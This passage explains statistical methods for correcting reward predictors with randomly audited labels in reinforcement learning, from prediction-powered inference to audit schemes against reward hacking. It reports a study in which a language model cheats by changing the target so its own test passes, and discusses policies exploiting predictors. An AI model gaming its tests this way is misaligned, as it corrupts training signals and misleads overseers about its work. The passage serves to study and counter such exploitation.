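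A repaired predictor may also become unreliable when policies train on it for more steps than the repair used. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trained new policies from scratch on its repaired rewards, and they were near-optimal in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. But the glucose policy got worse when trained for substantially more steps than the repair had used, so the paper recommends training for the same number of steps as during the repair.

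Developers of large models also check for exploitation during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models, describes regular audits of recorded episodes, because the policy changes and may find shortcuts that earlier screening missed. Episodes with confirmed exploitation got a reward of zero, and their share stayed below 2 percent throughout the final run. That figure excludes any exploitation the audits did not detect.

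### Correcting the average return

An audit can do more than raise an alarm. It also supplies the labels for the corrected average described earlier. With N recorded episodes, of which the expert has scored a random n, that estimate is

V̂ = (1/N) Σ R̂ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Rᵢ − R̂ᵢ),

where the first sum covers all the episodes and the second only the labeled ones.

Labeling episodes at random removes the predictor's bias from the estimate. Every episode has the same chance of a label, so the second term is, on average, the mean true return of all N episodes minus their mean predicted return. Adding the first term cancels the predicted return and leaves the mean true return. This works however bad the predictor is, as long as it was fitted on other episodes. If a network has memorized the 100 labels used for the correction, the second term is zero and the estimate is just the average prediction.

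A good predictor makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the policy's returns have a standard deviation of 1 point and the differences between labels and predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of 100 labels alone has a standard error of 1/√100, or 0.10. In the corrected estimate, the labels are used only to estimate the average difference, which has a standard error of 0.3/√100, or 0.03. Averaging the predictions over 10,000 episodes adds an error of about 0.01, bringing the total to about 0.031. Labels alone would reach that precision only with about 1,000 episodes labeled.

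This is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientific data such as protein measurements and satellite images. The method's confidence intervals need no assumptions about the machine-learning model and also work for quantiles and regression coefficients.

A poor predictor can make the plain correction worse than using the labels alone. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is 0.15 instead of 0.10. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the predictions an adjustable weight λ. For an average, the estimate becomes

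(1/n) Σ Rᵢ + λ × ((1/N) Σ R̂ⱼ − (1/n) Σ R̂ᵢ).

With λ = 1 this is the corrected estimate, and with λ = 0 it is the average of the labels. With the best λ and very many unlabeled episodes, n labels give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would without predictions, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true return. In the towel example, ρ is about 0.95, so 100 labels are equivalent to about 1,100. But the drawer-opening predictor described earlier had a correlation of only 0.07 on the robot's own candidate actions, which would make 100 labels equivalent to 100.5.

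Setting labels aside for the correction leaves fewer for fitting the predictor. *Cross-fitting* avoids this by dividing the 100 labels into, for example, five groups of 20 and scoring each group with a predictor fitted to the other 80. Every label then contributes to both the fitting and the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports that its version of this approach was consistently more powerful than setting some labels aside, and that its intervals varied less.

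### Correcting the policy's choices

To fix the policy, the correction to the predictor's scores has to differ between behaviors; knowing the correct average is not enough. Suppose the predictor scores drags correctly but overrates flings by 2 points, and flings make up 20 percent of attempts. Its scores are then 0.4 points too high on average. Subtracting 0.4 from every score corrects the average, but flings still score 2 points too high relative to drags, so training favors them as much as before.

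Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning*, built such a correction into Q-learning for medical treatments. Patient records often contain a treatment's outcome only in the doctors' notes, and reading the notes takes a lot of time. The learner therefore has a few records with known outcomes and many with only indirect signs, such as diagnostic codes. The method has three steps:

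1. Predict the missing outcomes from the indirect signs, the patient's features and the treatment.
2. Use cross-fitting to adjust the predictions until their errors on labeled records are uncorrelated with every feature in the Q-function.
3. Fit the Q-function to the adjusted predictions for all the unlabeled records.

In the towel example, if the Q-function has a feature for flinging, step 2 lowers the scores of flings by about 2 points and does not change the scores of drags. With 20 flings among the 100 labeled attempts, the standard error of that adjustment is 0.3/√20, or about 0.07 points.

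Sonabend-W and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the fitted Q-function approaches the one that true outcomes would give, even if the model in step 1 is wrong. They also proved that the estimate is at least as precise as one from the labeled records alone. They assume that the Q-function is linear in chosen features and that the labeled records are a random sample of all records. The second assumption fails if doctors read the notes mainly for the sickest patients. The method learns from a fixed set of records, so the correction does not have to account for a changing policy.

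### Noise in a corrected policy gradient

Online training could apply the same correction to each labeled episode's reward, after dividing the error by p, the probability that an episode is labeled. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that a similar weighting gives an unbiased estimate of how each policy update changes the rate of exploitation, as long as every response the verifier accepts has some chance of being audited.

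The drawback is that the correction adds noise. With p = 0.01 and differences of about 0.3 points, it adds a variance of 99 × 0.09, or about 8.9, to returns whose own variance is 1. Training on 10,000 such scores is therefore about as noisy as training on 1,000 true ones, which is still better than having only 100 true scores. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) proves more generally that, for policy gradients, adding low-fidelity samples with the best weight always reduces the variance if they are correlated with the high-fidelity ones.

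Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the harm this noise does in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. In one of their two tasks, a language model combines given numbers to reach a target and writes a test for its answer. It can cheat by changing the target so that the test passes. A passing answer gets a reward of 1.2, and an ordinary failure gets 0.2. A stricter program checks about 28 percent of the passing answers. About a quarter of answers were cheats at the start of training, which lasted 40 steps.

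The method that worked best at this budget starts with groups where few answers pass. The table compares each method with that one, using cheating rates from the last ten steps.

| Which answers get checked | Reward for a caught cheat | Runs | Cheating rate | Accuracy on new problems, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with fewest passes first | −0.8 | 3 | Below 1% | Baseline |
| Random groups | −0.8 | 1 | 50% | −5.3 |
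| Random answers | −5.94 | 3 | Below 1% | −6.1 to −11.8 |
| Random groups | Scaled-up correction | 3 | 0.4% to 2.2% | −8.0 to −11.5 |
| All passing answers | −0.8 | 3 | Below 2% | −2.2 to +2.1 |

Random checks with a fixed penalty failed because cheating still earned a higher average reward than failing honestly. A cheat received 1.2 when unchecked and −0.8 when caught, for an average of 0.64, while an honest failure received 0.2. Dividing the correction by 0.28, the probability of a check, lowers the reward for a caught cheat to −5.94 and the average to −0.8. This stopped the cheating but reduced accuracy. Checking every answer has the same average effect on the update as the scaled-up group correction, but it caused little or no drop in accuracy, so Li and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to randomness in the correction.

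Choosing the audit probabilities to reduce that randomness recovered most of the lost accuracy in one run, but this choice used 5,250 true labels in addition to the 1,498 for training.

The common practice of dividing scores by their group's standard deviation also breaks the correction. If one answer in a group of eight gets a very large negative reward, its normalized score falls only to about −2.5, and the other seven, including any uncaught cheats, each get about +0.35. With this normalization, cheating remained at 19 percent under the −5.94 reward.

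These results come from a setting with far more labels than the towel robot has. For the same prediction errors, labeling 1 percent of episodes adds about 38 times as much variance as labeling 28 percent. With 100 labels, refitting the predictor and checking the average is probably better than putting the labels directly into the gradient.

### Rare, severe errors

Repeated audits tend to find exploitation because training makes it more common. They are much worse at finding a severe failure that stays rare. Suppose the robot pulls a lamp off the table in one attempt in 1,000, and the predictor scores that attempt 6 when its true return is −100. A random sample of 100 attempts has a 90 percent chance of including no such accident. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, the audit needs about 3,000 labels.

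The learner gets no warning from the corrected estimate either. The estimate is still unbiased over many repetitions, but in a sample without an accident the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the learner calculates a standard error of 0.03. The true standard error is 0.34, about eleven times as large. The usual confidence interval assumes that the estimate is approximately normal. *PERRY* (2025) notes that this is a large-sample result, and 100 labels are too few for an error this rare. If none of the 100 contains an accident, the expert can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that accidents happen in fewer than about 3 percent of attempts.
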